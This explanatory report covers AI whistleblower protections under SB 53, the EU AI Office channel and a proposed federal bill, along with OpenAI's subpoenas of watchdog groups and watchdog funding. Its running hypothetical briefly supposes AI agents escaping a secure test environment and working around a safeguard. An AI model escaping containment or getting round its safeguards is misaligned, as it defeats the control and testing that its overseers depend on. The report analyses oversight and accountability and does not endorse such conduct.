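Mara might do better to look for a violation of SB 53 itself. Any employee can report one, whatever their job and however small the danger. If the company has publicly said that it tests its agents in a secure environment, and she has seen them escape, she can report that statement as materially misleading. She can also report that the company has ignored its own framework or failed to tell the state about an incident. The wording of a safety framework matters to insiders as well as to trackers, because staff have fewer violations to report when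 the company promises little.

SB 53 protects an employee who reports a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not explicitly protect her if she talks to a journalist, even in an emergency. The Act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

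The attorney general might not be able to do much with her report either. LawAI says he has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, which begins with claims under older, general laws, suggests that he may have more room to act than LawAI says. But he sued after an attack, so the case may not show that he could act on Mara's report in time to prevent one.

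If the company dismissed her, Mara could sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop retaliating. If she showed that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps because an employer's motive is usually hard to prove. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with $1 million for breaking a safety framework. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $10,000 is 0.002% of a year's revenue. The Act also doesn't mention the loss of company shares, which OpenAI threatened in its old exit agreements.

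### The anonymous channel and the late amendments

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must tell the person who reported every month what it is doing about the report. It must also brief its directors every quarter, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know.

Anonymity is hard to guarantee. If only four people ran the tests that Mara describes, her managers could probably guess who had written the report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. LawAI also found that an employee can use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but has a claim against retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel as intended, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under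 this part of the Act.

SB 53 requires only that the channel be "reasonable", a term it does not define. A company could have its own lawyers run the channel, although their duty is to the company, not the person reporting.

Under earlier drafts of the bill, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could have qualified for protection. Governor Newsom's expert group had also recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill, legislators limited its protection to employees in safety roles. San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, by contrast, protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard.

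The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports tech whistleblowers and had backed an early draft of the bill, called the narrowing concerning. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He said that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies, and that the companies had reasonable worries about trade secrets and bad publicity.

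That is a fair reason to limit where employees can take confidential information, but a weaker one for excluding contractors. SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, who have no obvious reason to publish a company's secrets. A contractor who tests a model may also know as much about its dangers as Mara does.

It is still unclear who asked for the changes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name anyone. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. His staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance", but neither fact shows who proposed the September wording.

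Mara would have stronger protection if she worked in New York. The RAISE Act leaves AI employees to rely on the state's existing employment law, which protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to LawAI, a threat of significant harm to one person is enough to meet that standard.

### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

On 24 November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting companies that develop AI models. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first channel in the world run by a regulator for AI insiders. AIWI gave officials some advice while they were drafting the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral source.

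Anyone who has learned something through their work can use the tool, including contractors, suppliers and people outside the EU. The AI Office invites reports of practices that may violate the AI Act and of activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Mara, who is in San Francisco, could therefore report her agent without naming a law that was broken.

She could write anonymously and exchange messages with the office through the tool. Three dedicated staff members receive the reports, and they need her consent before they give a third party anything that identifies her. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and to update her on its investigation within three months, or six at the latest.

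Legal protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act was due to begin on 2 August 2026. It covers people whose employment contracts fall under EU law. Under European law, an employee without this protection would have only confidentiality. AIWI argued that some protection already existed before that date, because the EU's whistleblower rules cover product safety and the AI Act is a product safety law. A court might accept that argument, but an employee would have to risk their job to test it.

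A colleague in Paris with the same evidence would be in a better position than Mara. She would need reasonable grounds to believe the company might be breaking the law. The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, so releasing the agent with a flimsy safeguard could be a breach. Mara struggles in California because the company decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient, while a European regulator can disagree with the company's judgment.

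Mara might get some protection by reporting to the US Securities and Exchange Commission if her information showed that the company had seriously misled its investors. She would have to report to the commission itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, does not protect people from retaliation if they have told only their employer. According to AIWI, she would not automatically lose this protection by also writing to the AI Office.

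### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would close much of the gap. It would forbid employers to punish anyone for reporting a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced system. It would also protect reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

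Mara would need to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had not responded properly. She could point to test results and a flimsy safeguard, and would not need to estimate a number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues say federal law has used this standard for decades, and that courts have not required a looming catastrophe before an employee may speak. Someone with a broader fear, such as that the whole industry is moving too fast, might find it harder to show that the danger was specific.

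Under the bill, an employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a manager, or any member of Congress. As in California, she would not be explicitly protected if she went to the press. The bill would therefore not have directly protected Jacob Coxon's posts or Daniel Kokotajlo's comment about his exit agreement, though it would have protected both men if they had taken a suitable complaint to Congress.

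If the company retaliated, Mara would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. The company could not make her give up these rights in a contract or force her into private arbitration first. The bill also bans retaliation involving the terms of "post-employment", which would probably stop a company from cancelling a former employee's shares for going to a regulator.

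The bill also covers former employees and independent contractors. Grassley's original text already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them. The following table shows how much a person's protection depends on their job and location if each person reports Mara's evidence to a government authority.

| Who reports it | Protection now | Under the federal bill |
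|---|---|---|
| Mara, a tester employed in California | Only if she reasonably believes the danger exceeds SB 53's threshold, or that the company has broken a law | Yes |
| A contractor running the same tests in California | Probably none | Yes |
| A salesperson employed in California | Probably only for reporting a broken law | Yes |
| A tester employed in New York | Probably yes | Yes |
| A tester employed in France | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company may be breaching the AI Act | Unclear |

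The bill would not pay whistleblowers. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) contrasts it with the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which can reward people who report securities fraud. Few employees could afford to give up their shares, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do, without some hope of compensation.

### Where the bill stands

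Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the proposal in the Senate, and 22 groups wrote to the chair of the responsible committee to support it, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Despite this support, the proposal has not had a vote.

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The bill then stalled for other reasons. On 14 July, a motion to begin debating it received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Democrats voted against the motion, and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost.

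In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any single senator can stop, but it didn't pass. This is weak evidence of how many senators support the bill, because senators from both parties were blocking one another's bills that week, including a popular one on children's online safety (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026).

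A separate proposal in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, included its own whistleblower protections. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, released the long draft in June with the Democrat Lori Trahan, and the two later split it into several bills. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

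His package would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office. Depending on the wording, Mara might gain a federal right but lose a state one.

The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November, The Legal 500 reported. Senator Tim Kaine said in Defense Daily's *Kaine* that month that he expected Congress to settle the defence bill and military spending at the same time. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still arguing over the contents of the defence bill at the start of December, and it is unclear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment.

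If neither bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats will then control both houses, but that won't necessarily hurt the proposal, which has drawn support equally from both parties. For now, California's law is almost the only protection Mara can rely on.

### What companies publish about their own channels

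Mara may decide to report the danger inside the company first, as most people do. About three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to raise the problem with their employer, according to its 2021 report.

AIWI quotes research by Kohn and others that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going outside. If most people tell their employer first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if both routes are equally dangerous. A better reason for caution about reporting internally is that a company's own policy usually gives employees no rights they can enforce in court. American tech companies typically reserve the right to dismiss staff at any time.

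She would at least want to read the policy before using it. AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign, which began in July 2025 and now has more than 35 signatories, asks frontier developers to let everyone read theirs. It rates companies on three levels, which AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out:

| Level | What the company makes public |
|---|---|
| 0 | That a policy exists, with a general promise not to retaliate and a contact address |
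| 1 | The policy itself, including who can report, what they can report, who investigates, how long it takes and how the company protects them |
| 2 | Evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, retaliation complaints and what happened to the people who reported |

In June 2026, OpenAI was at Level 1. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral were at Level 0, and no company had reached Level 2. The campaign had not moved any company up a level in almost a year.

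The ratings measure how open a company is about its policy, not how good the policy is, so a company that published a terrible policy could get a better rating than one that kept an excellent policy private. AIWI also applies its levels loosely, describing the items on its list as examples and not as strict requirements. One example of what a Level 1 company should publish is a clear statement that employees can enforce the policy, which AIWI could not find in OpenAI's policy.

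OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns, three pages long, in October 2024. AIWI and a group of specialists reviewed it and gave the company's leaders 13 recommendations. The new version, from January 2026, is 13 pages long. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI had significantly or partly followed eight of the recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical.

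Several of the changes would help someone in Mara's position. OpenAI now treats AI safety as a separate category of concern, including unsafe model outputs and gaps in testing, so an employee doesn't have to allege that anyone broke the law. The compliance team coordinates the process, which reduces the legal department's role. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. If the report was about retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it will check on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

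SB 53 was probably a stronger reason than AIWI's campaign for OpenAI to revise its policy at that moment. The law took effect that January and required an anonymous channel, and OpenAI cites it in the new policy. OpenAI also told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the group's recommendations arrived. The campaign may still have influenced some details, such as the response times.

OpenAI's policy still omits some of what SB 53 requires. AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things anyway, as AIWI acknowledged, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know she was entitled to them. She would also find nothing about how to appeal the outcome.

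OpenAI does not say that only certain staff can use the anonymous channel for reports under SB 53. AIWI takes this to mean that OpenAI treats all staff as covered employees, which would give a salesperson the same access to the channel as a safety tester.

Anthropic has published a narrower policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The scaling policy no longer contains the promise to pause, which removes one important breach that staff could report. If Mara worked at Anthropic and her managers had followed the scaling policy, her concern would probably fall outside this reporting process. SB 53 would still entitle her to an anonymous channel if the company counts as a large developer.

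Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each disclosed having an internal policy but had not made it public by AIWI's standard. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index evidently learned enough about Meta's policy to call it reasonable, which suggests that a company can show its policy to outsiders without much harm. AIWI similarly argues that complaint procedures contain no trade secrets. Companies in other industries, such as Heineken and Tata Steel, already publish theirs.

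Employees may know little more than outsiders do about their company's reporting system. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies and found that many did not know or understand their employer's system. One wrote that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower group are probably more worried than their colleagues. A company that disputes the findings could publish a staff survey, which is one of AIWI's Level 2 requests.

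A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms found that firms with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The study does not prove that reporting prevented the fines, since well-run firms may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. But it does suggest that companies have no reason to be proud of very few reports or embarrassed by many, though the fear of looking bad might make them hesitate to publish the number.

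### Help from outside the company

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern, even internally. A lawyer could read Mara's confidentiality and share agreements, judge whether she is a covered employee, and help her record what she knows without breaking the law. The order of her steps also matters, because she may need to go to the Securities and Exchange Commission to get its protection.

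An employee who reports a danger might not have to pay for a lawyer. AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with nonprofits and with lawyers who work for free. AIWI also helps whistleblowers apply for financial support through the Defense Grants programme, and publishes advice on digital privacy. Psst.org supports tech whistleblowers, and The Signals Network runs a protection programme for them.

Mara may also be unsure whether she is right. Her managers have seen the same test results and think the safeguard is good enough, and she can't show confidential results to a friend at another company. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for insiders in this position. They ask a question anonymously through a secure platform, then work with AIWI to choose independent experts to answer it. Mara might ask how reliable a type of safeguard is against an agent that looks for ways around it, without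 naming her employer or the model.

The service works only for questions that make sense without confidential details. An expert who hasn't seen the tests can't tell her whether this agent is dangerous. But a good answer could give her the "reasonable cause" that the law requires, or persuade her that her managers were right.

Mara has two weeks before the release, and the official timetables are all longer than that. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to give an update, SB 53 requires one every month, and the EU's AI Office may take three months to report its investigation's findings. If she wants an answer before the agent is released, she will probably have to get it from a lawyer or an outside expert.

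## How have companies responded, and who checks the watchdogs?

Some companies cooperate with the groups that examine them. Five of the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. Google replied to The Midas Project's questions about Deep Think, and OpenAI adopted several of AIWI's suggestions for its policy on raising concerns. Watchdogs say that other companies, including Cognition and Mistral, did not reply to them.

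A company usually benefits from answering watchdogs, because it can correct mistakes before publication and supply facts that outsiders couldn't find. But two companies, one still unnamed, turned to their lawyers.

In January 2026 The Information reported that the unnamed company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Such a letter demands that the recipient stop doing something and usually threatens a lawsuit, but it has no legal force of its own. Because the company has not been named, outsiders cannot ask it what it objected to. The campaign was asking for little, and its supporters included well-established groups such as Transparency International and the Government Accountability Project. AIWI carried on, and was still rating companies in June 2026.

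### Why OpenAI subpoenaed its critics

OpenAI's subpoenas were more serious, because a court can punish someone who ignores one. By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had disclosed receiving them, according to The Verge: The Midas Project, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the petition group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI also subpoenaed three people by name: Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

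The legal basis was Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's restructuring. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing Musk of repeated attacks on the company, including a "fake takeover bid", and asked the court to stop him. The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to look for evidence that Musk was secretly behind other critics.

Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the brief and the group's incomplete disclosure of its funding raised "legitimate questions", according to Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. He wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that the group had never spoken to him.

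Kwon's reason fit the other groups less well. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped with the Not For Private Gain letter, pointed out that The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had filed no brief in the case. Like Encode, though, all three had campaigned against the restructuring.

Kwon replied that some of these groups had "suddenly" formed after Musk sued, and named The Midas Project. He was roughly right about the timing, since Musk first sued at the end of February 2024 and Johnston dates his group to about March. But the group's first major target was Cognition, and Johnston said it had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. He added that the group had said Musk's management of xAI made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", Futurism reported.

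Musk did give the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, which made it more reasonable to investigate the institute. But a ten-year-old gift is weak evidence of who was paying for criticism of OpenAI in 2025.

### What OpenAI asked for

Kwon published the nine requests OpenAI had sent to Encode, to show that they were really about Musk. Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed them in *OpenAI #15* and concluded that they showed the opposite.

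Most of the nine do concern Musk. OpenAI wanted to know, for example, whether he had helped to set up Encode or given it money, and whether he had been involved in the open letter about the restructuring. But three requests went much further:

- the name of every Encode funder, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to them
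- all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI"

When Calvin received his subpoena in August, the California legislature was still debating SB 53. Goldman reports that OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom's office to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's Code of Practice. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. Either way, Encode's private messages would have shown OpenAI how Encode was lobbying on the bill.

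Kwon defended the word "all" as standard legal language that the two sides' lawyers then negotiate down, which is often true. He also said OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for Encode's work on both the lawsuit and the bill. This would justify a question about funding, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed every document about SB 53.

OpenAI made similar demands of the others. It asked LASST for material on two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501. Johnston said his subpoena amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

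James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell who was not among the recipients, told The Verge it was "really hard" to see how the question of Musk's funding was relevant to the lawsuit. Timothy Lee, a journalist, said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. But he thought it plausible that OpenAI had simply hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That explanation is less convincing because Kwon defended the subpoena to Encode as "a routine step in litigation" instead of blaming the lawyers.

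The most striking criticism came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He said OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He contrasted the subpoenas with the 2024 dispute over exit agreements, in which he believed the company had recognised and corrected its mistake.

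### How the requests ended, and what they cost

OpenAI seems to have got very little from its requests. Encode formally objected and handed over no documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Johnston's lawyer told him he didn't have to produce everything, and as of October he hadn't. Kwon wrote that month that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered, but that discovery, the stage for gathering evidence, was over. Neither Kwon nor Calvin mentioned any attempt to have a judge enforce the requests.

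The magistrate judge had already complained in August about "the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on 29 August that the judge had blocked, for the time being, further discovery into Musk's takeover bid and any involvement by Meta. Several of the requests to Encode touched on those subjects. OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute on 2 October, more than a month after the ruling.

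Even an unsuccessful subpoena is expensive to answer. Encode, which then had three full-time employees, found lawyers who worked for free, and Calvin estimated that this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Grimmelmann said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the recipients' legal fees.

The requests also threatened people who had spoken to the groups in confidence. The Midas Project had talked privately with former OpenAI employees for the OpenAI Files, and it held private information about people who had signed its open letter. If it had handed all of that over, OpenAI would have learned who its critics' sources were.

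Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal costs. He said that every insurer turned him down and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. His word is the only evidence for the refusals, and insurers might have hesitated anyway to cover a tiny group that publicly accuses rich companies of misconduct. If his account is right, the subpoena did lasting damage without producing any documents, because a lawsuit could force an uninsured group to close even if it would eventually have won.

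OpenAI's subpoena of the San Francisco Foundation is the hardest to defend. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said it had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. She also worried that the subpoenas were distracting people from OpenAI's restructuring, which the attorneys general were about to decide on.

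The subpoenas also alarmed people who had not received one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed them among the reasons nonprofit leaders were uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation. Some organisations may have decided to keep quiet, though nobody can count them. Most of the known recipients did speak out; The Midas Project, for example, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 twice in the following year.

### Who pays the watchdogs?

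OpenAI was entitled to wonder who funded its critics, even if a subpoena was a bad way to find out. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, said these groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked about their funding. She wanted to know whether their funders owned shares in OpenAI's competitors, The Decoder reported.

In some cases the answer is yes. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has also become one of the main donors to groups that monitor AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants that it recommended to him that year, including these:

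| Group | Recommended grant | Amount dependent on matching donations |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| Encode | $516,000 | None |
| AI Lab Watch | $371,000 | None |
| SaferAI | $311,000 | $111,000 |
| AIWI (as OAISIS) | $251,000 | None |
| LASST | $150,000 | $50,000 |

The six grants total about $2.1 million. The fund warned that Tallinn might not complete all of them, and the amounts don't show what share of each group's income he provides. But half a million dollars is a lot for an organisation with three full-time employees. The fund also recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, so some reporting on AI companies may depend on the same donor as the watchdogs.

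Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so the two scorecards that ranked Anthropic first in 2025 and 2026 came from a group he helped found and a group his money supports.

There is little sign that this connection decided the results. SaferAI put Anthropic only one percentage point ahead of OpenAI and published its reasoning for every score. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work. AIWI, which Tallinn also supports, rates Anthropic below OpenAI on publishing its whistleblowing policy. But the connection is still relevant to anyone using the scorecards to choose between the two companies.

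A shared outlook may influence watchdog groups more than anyone's shareholdings do. Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, helped assess applications for the fund. Groups that depend on such donors have a reason to keep looking for catastrophic risks, and perhaps less reason to examine how AI affects wages or privacy.

The field is also small, so the same people keep appearing. Mowshowitz, who defended Encode against OpenAI, was one of three people on the panel responsible for $504,000 of Encode's recommended grant. That doesn't undermine his criticism of OpenAI's requests, since Kwon published their wording himself. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. In 2026 she was one of seven reviewers who graded OpenAI for the Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI had also subpoenaed. OpenAI still came second, but readers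 can't see her grades.

The Midas Project was not on the fund's 2025 list, although the list does not include every grant. The group's largest institutional grant by late 2024 was $31,000 from the same fund, and most of its money came from individuals. It had about $50,000 in cash and pending grants, enough for roughly a year, and was trying to raise another $119,000. Johnston said some institutions had found the group hard to support because its adversarial work brought legal and reputational risks. He told The Verge that its tax filing for 2024 showed income below $75,000. The three full-time jobs it advertised in autumn 2025 would have cost much more than that, so it had probably found new money or expected to.

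Long before OpenAI's subpoena, a reader of The Midas Project's announcement asked who was behind the group. In *Is there a reason it’s impossible to find out who is involved*, the reader pointed out that, judging by its website, the group could be a competitor of the company it was targeting. Johnston replied that he had posted under his own name and that the group, as a nonprofit, would have to publish details of its funding in annual filings.

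The 2024 filing is only a partial answer, because American charities of this kind don't have to name their donors in the public version of their tax returns. It shows that Musk can't have given The Midas Project very much, but not who the donors were. Readers have to rely on Johnston's statements that the group has taken nothing from Musk.

### Advocacy and mistakes

Most of these groups collect evidence partly to win particular laws or decisions. Encode co-sponsored SB 53 and then publicly backed the accusation that OpenAI had violated it. The Midas Project reports what OpenAI has done and also says what it thinks the company should do. These aims affect what the groups look for and how they describe what they find, though they don't make the evidence false.

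OpenAI gets much of the watchdogs' attention. It is the subject of the OpenAI Files, the report card on its restructuring and The Midas Project's two best-known accusations under SB 53. The focus is reasonable, since no other frontier developer was asking two attorneys general to approve a change in its charitable structure. The Midas Project's trackers also cover xAI, Google and Anthropic, and Page says all the subpoenaed groups he named have criticised Musk. Still, the number of accusations against OpenAI is a poor measure of how it compares with companies that watchdogs have examined less closely.

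A 2026 investigation shows both the strengths and the risks of this kind of work. In April, Calvin received an email from "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. The email included the title of an article that had supposedly not yet been written, and the sender offered only a written interview with loaded questions. Calvin passed the email to Johnston.

Johnston examined the website's code and found that AI had written almost all of its 94 articles. He could reconstruct the form for generating one. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), he linked the site most directly to a public relations agency, Novus Public Affairs. Novus names the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory has connections with Leading the Future, a political fund associated with OpenAI executives.

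The evidence about the articles is strong because it comes from the site's own code. The evidence connecting the site to OpenAI is much weaker, because the link runs through three other organisations and doesn't show that OpenAI knew about the site. Both OpenAI and the fund distanced themselves from the site. Landymore called the links "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising" in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, though the headline alone suggests a more definite connection.

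The watchdogs have also made plain mistakes, none of which is known to have been corrected. Model Republic confused an honesty rate with a dishonesty rate, AIWI's totals for two companies don't match its own list of cases, and the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI two different overall grades in the same report. The *OpenAI Report Card* wrongly said that a new director had joined at the last minute, which made OpenAI look worse than it should have. Most of these errors are small, and none overturns a main finding.

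Johnston's account of his own subpoena was also slightly dramatic. He wrote that he "got a knock at my door in Oklahoma", but he was in California when the knock came. His roommate texted him about it, and the subpoenas arrived by email.

### What a trustworthy watchdog would publish

Nobody routinely checks the watchdogs. Tax authorities enforce the rules for charities, and reporters check the claims they print, but readers are left to check the rest themselves. They can reasonably expect a watchdog to publish its sources, give companies a chance to reply, name its large donors and correct its mistakes in public. No group discussed here is known to do all four.

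SaferAI is the best at showing its evidence, since readers can look up the reason for any score. The Midas Project linked each claim in the OpenAI Files to a source. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gives its reviewers but not their individual grades. The *OpenAI Report Card* doesn't name its author.

The institute invites every company it grades to answer its survey. The Midas Project asked Google for comment on Deep Think. AIWI sent its recommendations to OpenAI's leaders but did not contact companies for its case studies of anonymous whistleblowers, some of which contain serious allegations.

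Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is a good model for disclosing funding. It lists every donation of $70,000 or more with the donor, the amount and the month, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Smaller watchdogs may hesitate to do the same, because OpenAI demanded a list of donors, among other things, and donors might fear being next. They could still name their largest institutional donors and say whether any major donor owns shares in an AI company. SaferAI took a step in this direction when it disclosed its work for G42.

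A corrections page would be the easiest improvement, since each entry would need only the date, the original claim and the new wording. None of these groups is known for keeping one, although trackers regularly criticise AI companies for changing documents without telling anyone.

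## Does public exposure change how companies behave?

A company that changes a policy soon after a watchdog's criticism might have made the same change anyway, though the watchdog usually counts it as a success. A few researchers have found ways to estimate what companies would have done without the publicity, and most of their evidence comes from outside frontier AI.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

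The best of these studies is about workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator, can inspect only a tiny share of workplaces each year. To get more out of each inspection, in 2009 it standardised the practice of sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press when a fine passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

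Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A plant fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in the news. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below it. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces near plants just above and just below the cutoff.

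After an OSHA press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. The reduction was about 36% within ten kilometres and about 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

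The 210 figure is less certain than the 73%. A draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) reported the same 73% fall but conservatively put the equivalent at 40 inspections or more. The data come only from workplaces that OSHA inspected, sometimes because a worker had complained, so publicity could have affected which workplaces it inspected. But Johnson also found fewer inspections triggered by deaths and other serious accidents, which suggests that workplaces did become safer.

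Press releases led to measurable improvement by employers only in areas where unions were strong. The most likely explanation, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage and unions help them use it.

Watchdogs usually judge a campaign by whether the company they named has changed. Johnson's results suggest that they may overlook much of their influence, because a story about xAI's system card could prompt another developer to check its own. Nobody has measured whether this happens in AI.

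### Protests and share prices

Publicity can also affect a company through its investors. The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007) studied 342 protests against listed American companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. For each protest, they compared the company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements, from 20 trading days before the protest to five days after.

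On average, shares ended the period about 1% below the prediction. When King and Soule removed protests that coincided with other major company news, the gap shrank to 0.4% but remained statistically significant. Protests about workers or consumers hurt share prices more than other protests did. Each extra paragraph in the newspaper's report was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 percentage points.

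The size of the crowd made no clear difference, and neither did the number of organisations involved or whether they called for a boycott. King told BYU News that a protester's best weapon was "the media giving the story a lot of space". That fits the record of AI petitions, whose signature counts have been a poor guide to results.

King and Soule measured how investors reacted to protests, not whether the companies changed their behavior. They also had no data on protests that the newspaper ignored. They found that share prices fell less at companies that had already received a lot of press coverage, probably because investors learned little new from a protest. Frontier developers are among the most heavily covered companies in the world, so a protest outside OpenAI's office may not worry investors much.

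### The face-analysis audit

The closest thing to a test of public exposure in AI involves an older technology, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The systems made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to about 35% of darker-skinned women.

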